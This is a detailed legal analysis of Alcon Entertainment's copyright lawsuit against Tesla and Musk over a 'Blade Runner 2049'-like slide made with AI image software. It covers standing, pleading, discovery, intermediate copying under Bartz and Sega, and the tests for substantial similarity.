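
### Whether Alcon may sue

Standing here means the right to bring this claim. Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act gives it to the "legal or beneficial owner" of an exclusive right, for infringements committed while they owned that right. An owner can divide a copyright. For example, a studio might keep the right to make sequels and give one distributor the exclusive right to show the film in Europe. The distributor then owns the European right and can sue over it, and the studio may no longer be able to.

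The Ninth Circuit strictly enforces the rule that a copyright plaintiff must own an exclusive right in the work. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), it held that someone who had acquired only the right to sue could not bring the case.

Tesla pleads only that Alcon doesn't hold the rights it says Tesla violated, but its ninth defence suggests a possible reason. In it, Tesla says that if the slide infringes, the only loss was the fee for a clip licence, and that Sony and a Warner subsidiary bore that loss because of their licensed rights in the film. If those companies hold exclusive rights to license clips, Alcon may have trouble suing over the use of one. The argument would also mean that part of the injury fell on Warner's corporate group, which Alcon is suing for helping to cause it.

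But a licence removes the owner's standing only if it is exclusive and covers the right in dispute. Permission to license clips may not include the right to make new illustrations or to copy a film into an image generator. Even if Alcon transferred a right, it might still be able to sue as a beneficial owner, for example if it gave up legal title in return for royalties. The defence could therefore narrow the case without ending it, and the distribution contracts should show by how much.

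### No damage and no wilfulness

The remaining defences are mostly about what Alcon could recover. Even if Tesla proves that Alcon lost nothing, Alcon may be able to choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss. Tesla and Musk also oppose an injunction, arguing that any injury is neither immediate nor irreparable and that money would be an adequate remedy.

Good faith does not excuse copyright infringement. Tesla's own reply brief cites a case for the rule that infringement is a strict liability claim, so a defendant can be liable without intending to infringe. Intent does affect statutory damages, which normally range from $750 to $30,000 when the infringement isn't wilful. A court may award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

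Alcon will say that a refusal on the afternoon of the show gave Tesla every reason to know. Tesla can answer that it took the refusal seriously and switched to a picture it believed it could use. What Musk knew is less clear. Tesla denies that he received the information Alcon describes, but Musk, responding to the same paragraph of the complaint, pleaded only that he lacks enough knowledge to say whether its allegations are true.

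## How the slide was made, and what Alcon had to show

Whether Tesla switched in good faith to a picture it could use depends on where that picture came from. Alcon didn't see the slide being made, so it can only infer what happened. Tesla can know, but Judge Wu could not accept its account as true on a motion to dismiss.

### The two accounts

Alcon alleges that after the refusal, Tesla and Musk copied Image A, or the whole film or large parts of it, into an AI image generator and asked for a picture from the sequence in which K surveys the ruined Las Vegas, "or a similar direction". Alcon pleads this on information and belief, which means that it infers the facts and doesn't know them first-hand. The prompt is therefore Alcon's guess. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California put the prompt in quotation marks in its February 2026 ruling, so a reader could mistake it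 for text found in Tesla's files.

Alcon isn't sure who made the slide. In its First Amended Complaint, according to an April 2025 summary by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Alcon blamed an employee or agent of Tesla or Warner, "or even possibly" Musk.

In its answer of March 2026, Tesla admits that its employees created the slide with an Adobe Stock photo and Adobe Photoshop, and denies everything else in Alcon's paragraph on how the slide was made. It also denies all of the next paragraph, where Alcon alleges that the still or the film was fed into an AI generator. Tesla doesn't mention AI in describing what its employees did.

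Tesla's lawyers had disclosed more a year earlier. Bloomberg Law reported the gist in February 2025, and the defendants gave the details when they moved to dismiss again that March. Tesla (2025) said it had licensed a picture from a stock photo agency, then used AI editing software to insert a figure, which it described in the prompt as "Elon Musk in trench coat looking into the city".

Tesla has conceded, through its lawyers, that AI put the man into the picture. It hasn't conceded that AI made the ruined city, or that anyone gave the software a frame of the film. In its January brief, Alcon Entertainment (2026) wrote that Tesla and Musk admit using an AI image generator to create the slide. That is fair for the man, but overstates what Tesla conceded about the rest of the slide.

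Tesla's two descriptions can both be true. Since 2023 Photoshop has included Generative Fill, which adds objects to a picture from a typed description, so an employee who used it would have been using both Photoshop and an AI-driven editor. The 2025 description is harder to reconcile with Tesla's later denial, because the paragraph Tesla mostly denied includes the allegation that it used an AI image generator. Software that adds a man from a typed description has generated the man, though Tesla may be distinguishing a generator, which makes a whole picture, from an editor, which only changes one. Under *American Title v. Lacelaw* (1988), a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit may treat a factual statement in a party's brief as an admission but doesn't have to, so Alcon may try to hold Tesla to the earlier version.

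The prompt also slightly weakens Tesla's independent creation defence, because Tesla itself says that someone at the company asked for the man in the trench coat to be added. The prompt names Musk and doesn't mention K or *Blade Runner*, so its wording is not damning. But a man in a long coat looking at a city is a fair description of Image A, which Tesla had been trying to license.

Alcon Entertainment (2025) attacked this account as soon as it appeared, complaining in its March 2025 brief that no competent witness had vouched for it and that the defendants had supplied no information beyond their court filings. It also pointed out that Musk spoke on stage of the duster "he's wearing", which is an odd way to describe a picture of yourself. This point is fair but minor, because Musk pleads that he doesn't know how anyone else made the slide, so he may never have seen the prompt, and the figure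 has its back to the viewer.

In reply, Tesla argued that Alcon couldn't call the explanation implausible because Alcon had used it in one of its alternative theories. That argument also fails, because Rule 8(d) lets a plaintiff plead inconsistent theories, just as it lets Tesla plead inconsistent defences.

### Why Alcon could proceed on an inference

The Supreme Court set the modern pleading standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers had accused the regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete, mainly because the companies had stayed out of one another's territory. The Court held that this was not enough, since each company might have done so for its own reasons. A complaint must allege facts that suggest wrongdoing, not merely facts compatible with it.

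That could have been awkward for Alcon, which had no witness, no file and no prompt. The Ninth Circuit dealt with this sort of problem in *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), brought by a woman who had been acquitted of murder and accused a police detective of scaring off a defence witness. The court held that *Twombly* still allows a plaintiff to plead on information and belief in either of two situations:

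- the facts are "peculiarly within the possession and control of the defendant"; or
- the plaintiff bases the belief on known facts that make the inference of wrongdoing plausible.

The court took this rule from *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), in which record companies pursued an anonymous file-sharer. Like Alcon, they faced the difficulty that the copying had happened on someone else's computer.

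Tesla and Musk accepted that the rule exists, but argued that Alcon could no longer rely on information and belief once Tesla had told it how the slide was made. Judge Wu disagreed, writing that Alcon was "certainly not in a first-hand-knowledge position", apart from "Tesla's simple say-so". He was surely right, because otherwise any defendant could defeat a claim about its private conduct by writing to the plaintiff with an innocent explanation.

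The defendants also relied on *Reaper v. ACE American Insurance* (2024), in which a Ninth Circuit panel said that *Soo Park* had not created an exception to the usual pleading standards. Judge Wu pointed out that *Reaper*, unlike *Soo Park*, is unpublished and so doesn't bind other courts.

Tesla's better objection was that Alcon's theory was vague. In its March 2025 reply, Tesla noted that Alcon had hedged its alternatives with words like "possibly" and "seems likely", and argued that a court can't test an allegation of exact copying without an exact copy. That is true, and it makes the theory hard to assess. But if the copy exists, it is presumably on a computer belonging to Tesla, Musk or an AI software supplier, so Alcon could hardly have attached it to the complaint.

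Alcon also did not have to show that its version was more likely than Tesla's. It cited *Starr v. Baca* (2011), a prisoner's suit against the Los Angeles County sheriff, in which the Ninth Circuit held that a complaint survives if both sides offer a plausible explanation. A judge may dismiss the complaint only if the defendant's explanation is so convincing that the plaintiff's is no longer plausible.

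### The facts that made it plausible

In April 2025, Judge Wu relied mainly on Alcon's last-minute refusal and the slide's resemblance to the film stills. Given the deadline, he thought it "not at all implausible" that the defendants had used an AI image generator. He added that the differences between the pictures were not great enough to rule out the copying Alcon described.

The deadline supports Alcon's inference that Tesla used AI, which Tesla's lawyers had more or less said already. It is little evidence of what Tesla put into the AI. An employee in a hurry could have uploaded the still, but could equally have typed a description, since many image generators can produce an orange ruin without a source image.

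The resemblance also doesn't prove that anyone uploaded Image A. It could have come from an upload, from a prompt describing Image A, or from a stock photo that looked like it, and only an upload would fit Alcon's literal copying theory as Judge Wu summarised it. The differences between the pictures don't rule out an upload, because an image generator given a still can return something that looks quite different.

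By February 2026, Judge Wu had the Third Amended Complaint and listed several more allegations from it. One was that Image A is the film's most recognisable still, which helps explain why Tesla would want that picture.

Alcon also alleged that Tesla already had a high-resolution digital copy of Image A by October 10. This seems to be Alcon's strongest point. If Tesla had the file, nobody needed to find a copy of the film, and uploading the still would have taken seconds. But the allegation is unproven, and Tesla's answer denies the paragraph that contains it, partly on the ground that Tesla lacks knowledge of what Warner's side did. An email with the file attached would presumably settle whether Tesla had it.

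Musk's connection to xAI, the AI company that runs the Grok chatbot, is weaker evidence. Alcon left it out of the First Amended Complaint but offered in its March 2025 brief to add it "if necessary", which Tesla dismissed as a new hypothetical. Alcon later added the connection, and Judge Wu cited it. It shows that Musk had access to an image generator, but anyone with an internet connection had that in 2024. xAI is also a separate company from Tesla, and Tesla's employees say, through its lawyers, that they used Adobe software.

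Judge Wu's list also included the allegation that Tesla and Musk copied the still or film into a generator and gave it the prompt. Alcon needs to prove this allegation, so only the others can support an inference that it is true.

He did not adopt Alcon's argument that unauthorised copying into AI systems is "currently rampant", for which it cited lawsuits against OpenAI and Stability AI. Those suits are about companies that allegedly copied works to train their models, so they are weak evidence that a Tesla employee uploaded a film still in October.

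This is enough for plausibility but far short of proof. The plausibility standard still limited Alcon's case, since Judge Wu refused to draw the same inference against Warner because Alcon hadn't plausibly connected Warner to the alleged copying.

### The stock photo and the size of the film

Judge Wu could not credit the stock photo in April 2025 because Tesla argued that it contradicted Alcon's theories. In February 2026 he did not need to consider the other materials that Tesla and Musk had asked him to take judicial notice of, because he did not reach the question of similarity.

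The photo could have shown that Tesla had a lawful starting point, and comparing it with the slide would have shown what Tesla changed. But it would not have settled the matter, because it could not rule out that the designer also worked from a film still.

In their December 2025 motion, the defendants called the allegation that they copied the entire film "especially implausible given its size", and said that common generators, including Grok and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, don't accept video uploads. Alcon answered that people have been copying whole films onto computers without permission for at least two decades, and that Adobe sells AI image tools that work on video. It added that even if the public could not upload a film to Grok, Musk controls the company that makes it and could have arranged for someone to do so.

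Alcon also argued that Tesla had so little time that it might have uploaded the whole film instead of picking out scenes. This seems backwards, because if Tesla already had a high-resolution copy of the exact still it wanted, as Alcon alleges, using it would have been much quicker than finding and uploading a feature film. Alcon's better reason for suspecting a larger upload is that, in its view, the slide resembles parts of the Las Vegas sequence that don't appear in Image A.

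Judge Wu did not decide who was right. He held that he could not consider the size of the film or the limits of the generators because neither was in the complaint. Tesla can raise both points again with evidence, but neither would rebut the simpler allegation that somebody uploaded one still from the film.

### What discovery could settle

The court has assigned Magistrate Judge Rozella A. Oliver to this case. In the Central District, a magistrate judge usually handles disputes about discovery, the exchange of documents and sworn testimony before trial.

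Warner's records matter too, because its staff dealt with Tesla's request for the still. Judge Wu had paused the case against Warner until he decided the motion by Tesla and Musk, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Briefing schedule set for Tesla's, Musk's motion to dismiss* (2025). His February ruling removed the reason for that pause. As of June 2026, the latest development on Chat GPT Is Eating the World's case page was the defendants' answers from March, and the page listed no discovery ruling, schedule or trial date.

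Alcon will presumably want the following:

- **The stock licence.** Adobe's records should show which picture Tesla licensed and when. A purchase just after the refusal would fit either side's story. One from days earlier would suggest that Tesla had an alternative ready, and would weaken Alcon's account of a last-minute scramble. It would also help to know how the contributor made the picture, since Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated images.
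- **The layered Photoshop file.** A flattened picture shows only the result, while a working file can keep the stock photo, the added figure and the lettering on separate layers. If an employee used Generative Fill, the file may preserve the prompt and the rejected versions. Its metadata may also identify other files from which someone pasted material.
- **Prompts and upload logs.** These could show whether the software received only words or also a picture. Naming Photoshop doesn't answer this, because Adobe began testing an option in April 2024 that lets users guide its AI with an uploaded reference image. If Tesla no longer has the logs, Alcon could subpoena Adobe or another supplier, though they may not have kept them.
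- **Messages from that afternoon.** David Adametz, the Tesla manager who took part in the exchange with Sony, is an obvious person to ask. An instruction to "make something like the Blade Runner one" would help Alcon on whether Tesla had the film in mind, but it would not prove an upload. An instruction to avoid the film would help Tesla.
- **Testimony.** Under Rule 30(b)(6), Alcon can require Tesla to provide a witness who will answer for the company on how it made the slide. That would meet Alcon's complaint that no competent person has vouched for the stock photo account.

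Alcon should also ask whether anyone opened Image A in Photoshop. Pasting the still into a working file would make a copy of it, even if no AI was involved and the designer later deleted that layer. Alcon has built its literal copying claim around image generators, so it might need to amend the claim to rely on such a copy.

The files could hurt Alcon just as badly, because the literal copying theory that got it past the motion to dismiss is probably also the easiest one for Tesla to disprove. If Tesla moves for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute, Alcon will no longer be able to rely on allegations made on information and belief. Tesla might produce a complete working file that begins with the stock photo, contains the "Elon Musk" prompt and has no trace of the film, along with an employee who swears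 that this was all they used. Alcon would then need its own evidence of literal copying to sustain the claim.

Designers don't always save every draft, and Alcon says this slide was made in a rush, so the records may be incomplete. Tesla had a duty to preserve relevant files once it could reasonably expect a lawsuit, and at the latest when it learned of this one. If Tesla lost files through carelessness, the judge could order measures under Rule 37(e) to make up for the harm to Alcon. He could tell jurors to presume that the missing files were unfavourable to Tesla only if he found that Tesla meant to deprive Alcon of them.

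## Whether copying a film into an image generator can infringe by itself

Tesla and Musk argue that even if the files show that someone at Tesla uploaded the film still to an image generator, Alcon should lose unless the finished slide is itself too similar to the film. Judge Wu cautiously rejected that argument in February 2026, which is the main reason the case is still going.

Judge Wu had avoided the question in April 2025. Tesla and Musk spent nearly all of their motion arguing that the slide wasn't substantially similar to the film, and raised their legal objection to the literal copying theory only in their reply brief. In his ruling (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), Wu called that too late because they had known about the theory when they filed the motion. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk to Face Trimmed 'Blade Runner 2049' AI Ad Suit* (2025) reports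 that at the hearing he said their lawyers hadn't written a solid argument against the theory and suggested a settlement.

The lawyers did write an argument in December 2025, when they moved to dismiss the Third Amended Complaint.

### The argument that only the slide counts

Tesla and Musk began with the wording of Alcon's complaint, which defines the "Infringing Works" as Image C and the 11 seconds of the event recording that contain it. The definition leaves out any uploaded copy, so they called the alleged upload merely "the method of Image C's creation", which wouldn't matter unless Image C itself infringed.

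They then quoted one of Judge Wu's earlier rulings against him. In *DuMond v. Reilly* (2021), a dispute over two novels, he had written that "the method of copying . . . matters not at all" and that the only question was whether the final expression was substantially similar. He decided that it wasn't and dismissed the claim for good.

Their remaining point concerned intermediate copying, which is copying a work while making something else that does not contain the copy. Tesla (2026) cited half a dozen trial-court decisions, mostly to argue that such copying can infringe by itself only in software cases.

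The most useful of these for Tesla was a suit over Disney's animated film *Zootopia*. The screenwriter Gary Goldman devised characters for a franchise that included a cartoon world also called "Zootopia", and his company, Esplanade, accused Disney of taking them. At the hearing, Esplanade's lawyer asked for a chance to claim intermediate copying in case the judge found the finished film too different. Judge Michael Fitzgerald of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused, writing in *Esplanade Productions, Inc. v. The Walt Disney Company, et al* (2017) that he couldn't find "a single case" imposing liability for copying a script, book or cartoon on the way to a new and dissimilar work. He would have dismissed the claim even if Esplanade had pleaded it, he wrote, because its complaints focused on the finished film, trailer and merchandise, not "rough drafts, outtakes,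 and the like".

This position makes sense because people often copy while making new work. A set designer pins film stills to a wall, and a novelist types out a page by a writer she admires to see how it works. If courts look only at the finished work, such people can start close to a source and end up with something different, without anyone having to litigate over their drafts. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *See v. Durang* (1983), a case about two plays: "Copying deleted or so disguised as to be unrecognizable is not copying."

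### How Judge Wu answered it

Judge Wu wrote that however Alcon defined "Infringing Works", it had also alleged in the same complaint that Tesla and Musk violated its reproduction right by literal copying. This is a reasonable way to read a complaint, though Alcon could have avoided the problem by adding the uploaded copy to its definition. Loeb & Loeb's *Ryder v. Cameron* (2026) reports that his court later distinguished Alcon's case from a suit over the *Avatar* sequels because Alcon had expressly pleaded both theories.

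Judge Wu stood by his statement in *DuMond* but limited it to cases of the same kind. The plaintiff there alleged only that a published book infringed her own. She argued that a particular method of analysing the novels would reveal "clusters of similarities" and the distances between them. How the defendant had copied could matter only if it helped to show that the two books were alike, and Judge Wu found that they weren't.

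Alcon also alleges that Tesla and Musk infringed by making the copy used as input to the image generator. If someone photocopies an entire cookbook as research for a different cookbook, whether the photocopying was lawful doesn't depend on whether the new recipes resemble the old ones. Judge Wu's reasoning on this point is convincing and needs no special rule for AI.

His treatment of *Esplanade* is weaker. He observed that "now that the age of AI is upon us", lawsuits over what might be called intermediate copying were going ahead, citing *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) as an example. He took this to suggest that a copyright owner need not look only to end products. He wrote that older decisions, even ones as recent as *Esplanade*, "might be of limited utility in the current era".

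New technology alone is a weak reason to depart from *Esplanade*. Congress hadn't changed the reproduction right since 2017, and a film still on an image generator's server is a copy in the same sense as a film still on any other computer. If *Esplanade* was right in 2017, Judge Wu needed to explain why AI made it wrong.

He could have distinguished *Esplanade* as he distinguished *DuMond*, by looking at what the plaintiff had pleaded. Esplanade raised intermediate copying only at the hearing, whereas Alcon accused Tesla of feeding its film to an AI in its first complaint. Alcon Entertainment's *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) made this argument. Tesla replied, correctly, that Judge Fitzgerald had not relied on Esplanade's delay alone. But Fitzgerald's other main reason was that Esplanade's pleadings concentrated on the finished products, and Alcon's did not.

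In any case, Judge Wu was free to disagree. Judge Fitzgerald sits on the same trial court, and one district judge's decision does not bind another. The Ninth Circuit affirmed *Esplanade* in 2019, but its unpublished decision doesn't bind Judge Wu either.

### What Bartz decided

In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, for copying their books. They did not claim that Claude had given its users infringing text. The case interested Judge Wu because the only copies in dispute were those Anthropic had made for its own purposes.

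Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, considered the copies separately according to where Anthropic got them and what it did with them:

- **Copies used for training.** Anthropic copied books to train its language models. Judge Alsup found this highly transformative and held that it was fair use.
- **Scans of purchased books.** Anthropic bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals. This was also fair use, because it replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned with a digital one.
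- **Pirated library copies.** Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent central library. Judge Alsup held that this was not fair use, and that Anthropic couldn't excuse it by pointing to the training it might do later.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

The library ruling supports Alcon more than Judge Wu's brief citation might suggest. Anthropic faced a trial over files that no customer ever saw, and nobody claimed that the output infringed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only finished products can infringe.

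However, *Bartz* doesn't settle whether an input copy can infringe at all when the output is lawful, which is the question Tesla raised. Anthropic had sought judgment only on fair use, so Judge Alsup didn't need to decide it. The copying also differed, because Anthropic copied millions of books to build a general-purpose model, while Alcon alleges that someone gave a finished model one film, or one still, to get one picture.

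The source of the copy may matter too. Alcon alleges, and Tesla denies, that Tesla had a high-resolution file of Image A. If it did, the file may have come from people trying to arrange a licence, which would distinguish Tesla from a company that downloaded books from a pirate site. But sending a file for approval doesn't give permission to make new pictures from it.

Judge Wu was right that such lawsuits were proceeding, and they have continued since. The photo agency Getty Images accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs to train an image generator, and in April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let Getty pursue most of its case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). That too is only a ruling on the pleadings, and it also concerns training.

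In a related dispute, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence even though its search tool, trained on Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points, didn't show those summaries to users. The Third Circuit agreed to hear an appeal. That court covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so its view might persuade Judge Wu but couldn't bind him.

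### The older and stronger precedent

*Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit's leading decision on intermediate copying, binds Judge Wu, unlike *Bartz*. He didn't cite it, though both sides had discussed it in their briefs.

Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. It bought Sega cartridges and converted their machine-readable code into human-readable form. Its engineers studied printouts of this code to learn what a cartridge needed to run on the console, then wrote their own games. Sega sued over the copies Accolade made in the process.

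The Ninth Circuit held that this sort of copying may infringe "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes those rights". But it found fair use because taking the code apart was the only way to get at its functional features, which copyright doesn't protect, and Accolade had a legitimate reason for wanting them.

*Sega* therefore contradicts the broadest version of Tesla's argument. Tesla answers that the rule applies only to software. It points out that the *Sega* court set aside several earlier cases because those plaintiffs had alleged infringement "only as to the final work of the defendants". Judges in *Esplanade* and in *Quirk v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a novelist's suit over a film, read this passage as excluding books, scripts and characters from the rule.

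That reading is doubtful. On its face, the passage is about what those plaintiffs chose to sue over, not what kind of work they owned. It would not cover a film company that does sue over the intermediate copy. The Ninth Circuit also drew its rule in *Sega* from *Walker v. University Books* (1979), which did not involve software. Walker had designed a set of cards for consulting the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination, and the court held that a rival's blueprints for a competing set could infringe before the rival had published any cards.

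If anything, the difference between software and films matters more to the fair use defence than to liability. Accolade escaped liability because code has working parts that a competitor can't see without copying it. A still from a film has no such hidden parts, since anyone can look at it and take its ideas. Judge Bibas drew a similar distinction in *Thomson Reuters*, where he declined to follow the fair use cases on intermediate copying partly because they were about computer code. Tesla may therefore weaken its own defence if it argues too firmly that films aren't like software.

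Alcon makes the opposite mistake when it argues that image generators "arguably" treat creative works like software to be reverse engineered. The comparison doesn't fit Alcon's own allegations well, because Accolade was looking for technical requirements, whereas Tesla allegedly wanted a picture that looked like the film. By making the comparison, Alcon also invites Tesla to claim the defence that worked for Accolade, and Alcon doesn't need the comparison if the rule in *Sega* covers films anyway.

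Alcon also cites three decisions from Judge Wu's district about unfinished works. In *Walt Disney Productions v. Filmation* (1986), the defendant had a script, storyboards and a trailer for an unfinished animated film. It argued that Disney couldn't sue yet. The court disagreed, saying it didn't matter that the defendant regarded its copies as "mere interim steps towards some final goal". The other two cases, about a screenplay that James Bond's owners objected to and an unfinished *Star Trek* film, had similar outcomes.

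Tesla argues that all three cases are different because the drafts were themselves the accused works, and the judges looked for similarity between those drafts and the originals. Tesla is right, so none of the cases establishes that someone can infringe at the input stage and then produce a lawful result. But they evidently allow an owner to sue over something the public has never seen, which undermines another of Tesla's authorities, *Silas v. HBO* (2016). The judge there preferred to consider a finished television series rather than its unpublished scripts because published works are the ones that cause injury.

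### Does literal copying need substantial similarity?

The February ruling appears to contradict itself. Near the start, Judge Wu repeated the rule from *Skidmore* that unlawful appropriation requires the works to "share substantial similarities". Three pages later, he wrote that Alcon's literal copying theory "does not appear to require" any assessment of substantial similarity, and he did not explain how to reconcile the two statements.

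Tesla had quoted the Ninth Circuit's statement in *Skidmore* that "only substantial similarity in protectable expression may constitute actionable copying". Under Tesla's interpretation, proof that somebody uploaded the film would satisfy only the first half of the test. Alcon would still have to prove the second half by comparing the film with the slide.

The contradiction mostly disappears because the two claims require different comparisons. For the claim about the slide, a court must compare the film with the slide. For the claim about the upload, the accused copy is the uploaded file, so the court should compare the film with that file. If the file is an exact duplicate, it contains all of the film's protected expression, and no further comparison is needed. Judge Wu may have meant only that there was nothing to assess.

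This would also explain *Skidmore*, which was about two different songs. Nobody alleged that Led Zeppelin had duplicated a recording, so the court had no reason to discuss identical copies.

Alcon prefers a different explanation. Citing *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, it argues that substantial similarity applies only to its other theory, which it calls "nonliteral" copying. The two explanations usually lead to the same result, but they could differ if the defendant copied a very small part of the work exactly.

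In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the plaintiff alleged that the producer of Madonna's "Vogue" had copied a 0.23-second horn sound from an earlier recording. The Ninth Circuit held that even if he had, the copying was too trivial to infringe, because an average listener wouldn't recognise where the sound came from. So even when no defence like fair use applies, literal copying infringes only if the defendant took more than a trivial amount.

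If Tesla uploaded all of *Blade Runner 2049*, it plainly copied more than a trivial amount. If it uploaded only Image A, it copied one image from a 163-minute film with roughly 235,000 frames, and Alcon is suing over the copyright in the film as a whole. That is a tiny fraction of the film, but a single still has its own composition, lighting and costume, and Alcon says Image A is the most recognisable in the film. A court is unlikely to treat it like the quarter-second of horns that the Ninth Circuit found too trivial to infringe in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone*.

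Tesla could also argue that one private working copy is too trivial to sue over. In *Knickerbocker Toy v. Azrak-Hamway* (1982), the Second Circuit, in New York, refused to hold a toy company liable over an office copy that it had never used. The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), where it revived a claim against a company that had downloaded an unauthorised copy of a drafting program but said it had never installed or used it. Tesla's alleged copy would be harder to call trivial than either of these, because Tesla would have used it to make a slide for a worldwide livestream.

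None of this would help Alcon if the employee only typed a description. But if the employee uploaded a picture, the service would normally have stored the file and converted it into numbers that guide the new image. The Copyright Act requires a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration", and a stored file easily does.

### Why one theory keeps the whole claim alive

Alcon pleaded a single claim of direct infringement against Tesla and Musk, on two theories. In April 2025, Judge Wu explained that he doesn't typically "dismiss" theories or parts of claims on a Rule 12(b)(6) motion. Because the literal copying theory survived, the whole claim survived, and he did not resolve the dispute over similarity. He did the same in February 2026.

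Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 8(d)(2) supports him. Under that rule, a pleading that offers alternative theories is sufficient if any one of the theories is sufficient. Alcon relied on the rule in its brief.

The result is still a little odd. Everyone agrees that Judge Wu can look at the film and the slide, so he might have been able to decide the similarity question without any discovery. The upload is a question of fact that he can't answer without it. Because the upload theory survived, the similarity question has to wait for the upload question, and Alcon can keep pressing what Judge Wu called its "creative" theories about what the film's copyright protects, even though he hasn't ruled on any of them.

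An early ruling that the slide was not too similar to the film would have helped Tesla considerably. It would have narrowed the suit to a private copy that may not exist, removing the claim over the picture that Tesla admits it streamed to the public. But the case would have continued, so Judge Wu evidently saw no reason to work through a long argument about similarities such as trench coats and orange light.

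Tesla can challenge the two theories separately at summary judgment, because Rule 56(a) allows a party to seek judgment on part of a claim. Tesla could ask Judge Wu to reject the literal copying theory if Alcon finds no evidence of an upload, or to reject the similarity theory even if Alcon finds such evidence.

### What Judge Wu left undecided

The judge was tentative even on the legal point that Tesla lost, calling Alcon's theory "seemingly-valid" and saying only that it did not "appear" to need a finding of substantial similarity. He did not hold that every unlicensed upload infringes, consider whether a single still would be enough, or find that anyone had uploaded anything. He also left the question of fair use for later.

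Judge Wu also did not decide who would be liable for the upload, a question that Musk's "no volitional conduct" defence will raise. Alcon has since asked him to compel Musk to give a deposition (sworn testimony before trial), according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

Before final judgment, a party usually can't appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. To get the Ninth Circuit's opinion sooner, Tesla and Musk would ordinarily need Judge Wu to certify the question under section 1292(b) of the federal judicial code, and the appeals court would then have to agree to hear the appeal. They could fairly say that judges disagree, since Judge Wu and Judge Fitzgerald take different views in the same courthouse. Without an early appeal, Judge Wu can still revise his ruling under Rule 54(b) at any time before final judgment.

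## Whether the slide is too similar to the film

If Alcon can't prove that anyone uploaded the film or a still, its case will depend on the slide itself. It will then have to show that the slide is substantially similar to the film, even for its claim that the slide is an unlicensed derivative work. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright's suit over *E.T.*, the Ninth Circuit held that a later work doesn't infringe merely because its maker based it on an earlier one.

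In its February 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California did not decide whether the slide is too similar to the film. It mentioned only "general similarities" between Image A and the slide, as support for Alcon's allegation of an upload. On the arguments so far, Tesla looks more likely to win on similarity, though its case is weaker than Tesla presents it in its briefs.

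### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit uses two tests for substantial similarity, and a plaintiff must pass both. The first, the extrinsic test, is an objective comparison that a judge can carry out alone. Alcon Entertainment, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition* (2026), set out the three steps, quoting a case about the musical *Jersey Boys*:

1. The plaintiff identifies similarities between the two works.
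2. The judge disregards any that rest on material copyright doesn't protect.
3. The judge decides how broadly copyright protects what remains, taken as a whole.

The third step depends on how many ways there are to express the idea. In *Mattel v. MGA* (2010), a dispute over Bratz dolls, the Ninth Circuit said there were "gazillions of ways" to make a film about an alien attack, but few to paint a red ball on a blank canvas. The film would therefore get broad protection, while the painting would be protected only against nearly identical copies. Alcon infers that science-fiction films always get the broadest protection. Tesla replied in January 2026 that no such rule exists. *Blade Runner 2049* will probably get broad protection anyway, but only for the elements that remain after the second step.

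If Alcon passes the extrinsic test, a jury applies the intrinsic test, which is based on an ordinary person's subjective impression of the two works. Alcon would probably do better there, because a juror who has seen the film may well recognise it in the slide at once. But a plaintiff who fails the extrinsic test never reaches the jury on this issue.

Judges in the Ninth Circuit sometimes decide early in a case whether two works are too similar. Chat GPT Is Eating the World understated how often this happens when it said Tesla and Musk's December 2025 motion to dismiss was unlikely to succeed because similarity is a factual question. Judge Wu himself has dismissed several copyright claims after comparing the works at that stage. In *Jangle Vision v. Alexander Wang* (2022), he did so even though he thought the defendant's works might be "inspired by, or even similar to, in a layman's sense,"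 the plaintiff's characters.

*Skidmore* also makes Alcon's task harder because it abolished the Ninth Circuit's "inverse ratio rule", under which a plaintiff with strong proof that the defendant had access to its work needed to show less similarity. That rule would have favored Alcon, since Tesla had asked for Image A only hours before the show. The jury in *Skidmore* had found that Led Zeppelin had access to the earlier song, "Taurus", but that "Stairway to Heaven" was not substantially similar to it.

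### What the judge must strip out

Besides ideas, the judge must disregard *scènes à faire*, the stock scenes and details that follow from a premise. In *Benay v. Warner Bros.* (2010), two screenwriters sued over *The Last Samurai*. In both their screenplay and the film, an American war veteran goes to Japan to help the emperor fight a samurai rebellion. The Ninth Circuit held that scenes in the Imperial Palace and on the army's training grounds followed from that premise, so the writers couldn't claim them. Tesla makes the same argument about a ruined city, orange light and a man in a long coat, which it calls common in westerns as well as science fiction.

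The related doctrine of merger applies when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because protecting the expression would then give its author a monopoly on the idea. In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian* (1971), for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to let a jeweller stop a rival from selling jewelled pins shaped like bees.

Merger is the weaker of the two arguments for Tesla. Nobody needs orange haze to show a dismal future, and the 1982 *Blade Runner* showed one with neon lights and rain. Alcon Entertainment made a similar point in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition* (2025), saying that Musk could have chosen other films. But this doesn't answer the stock-scene argument, because a scene can be a cliché even when alternatives exist.

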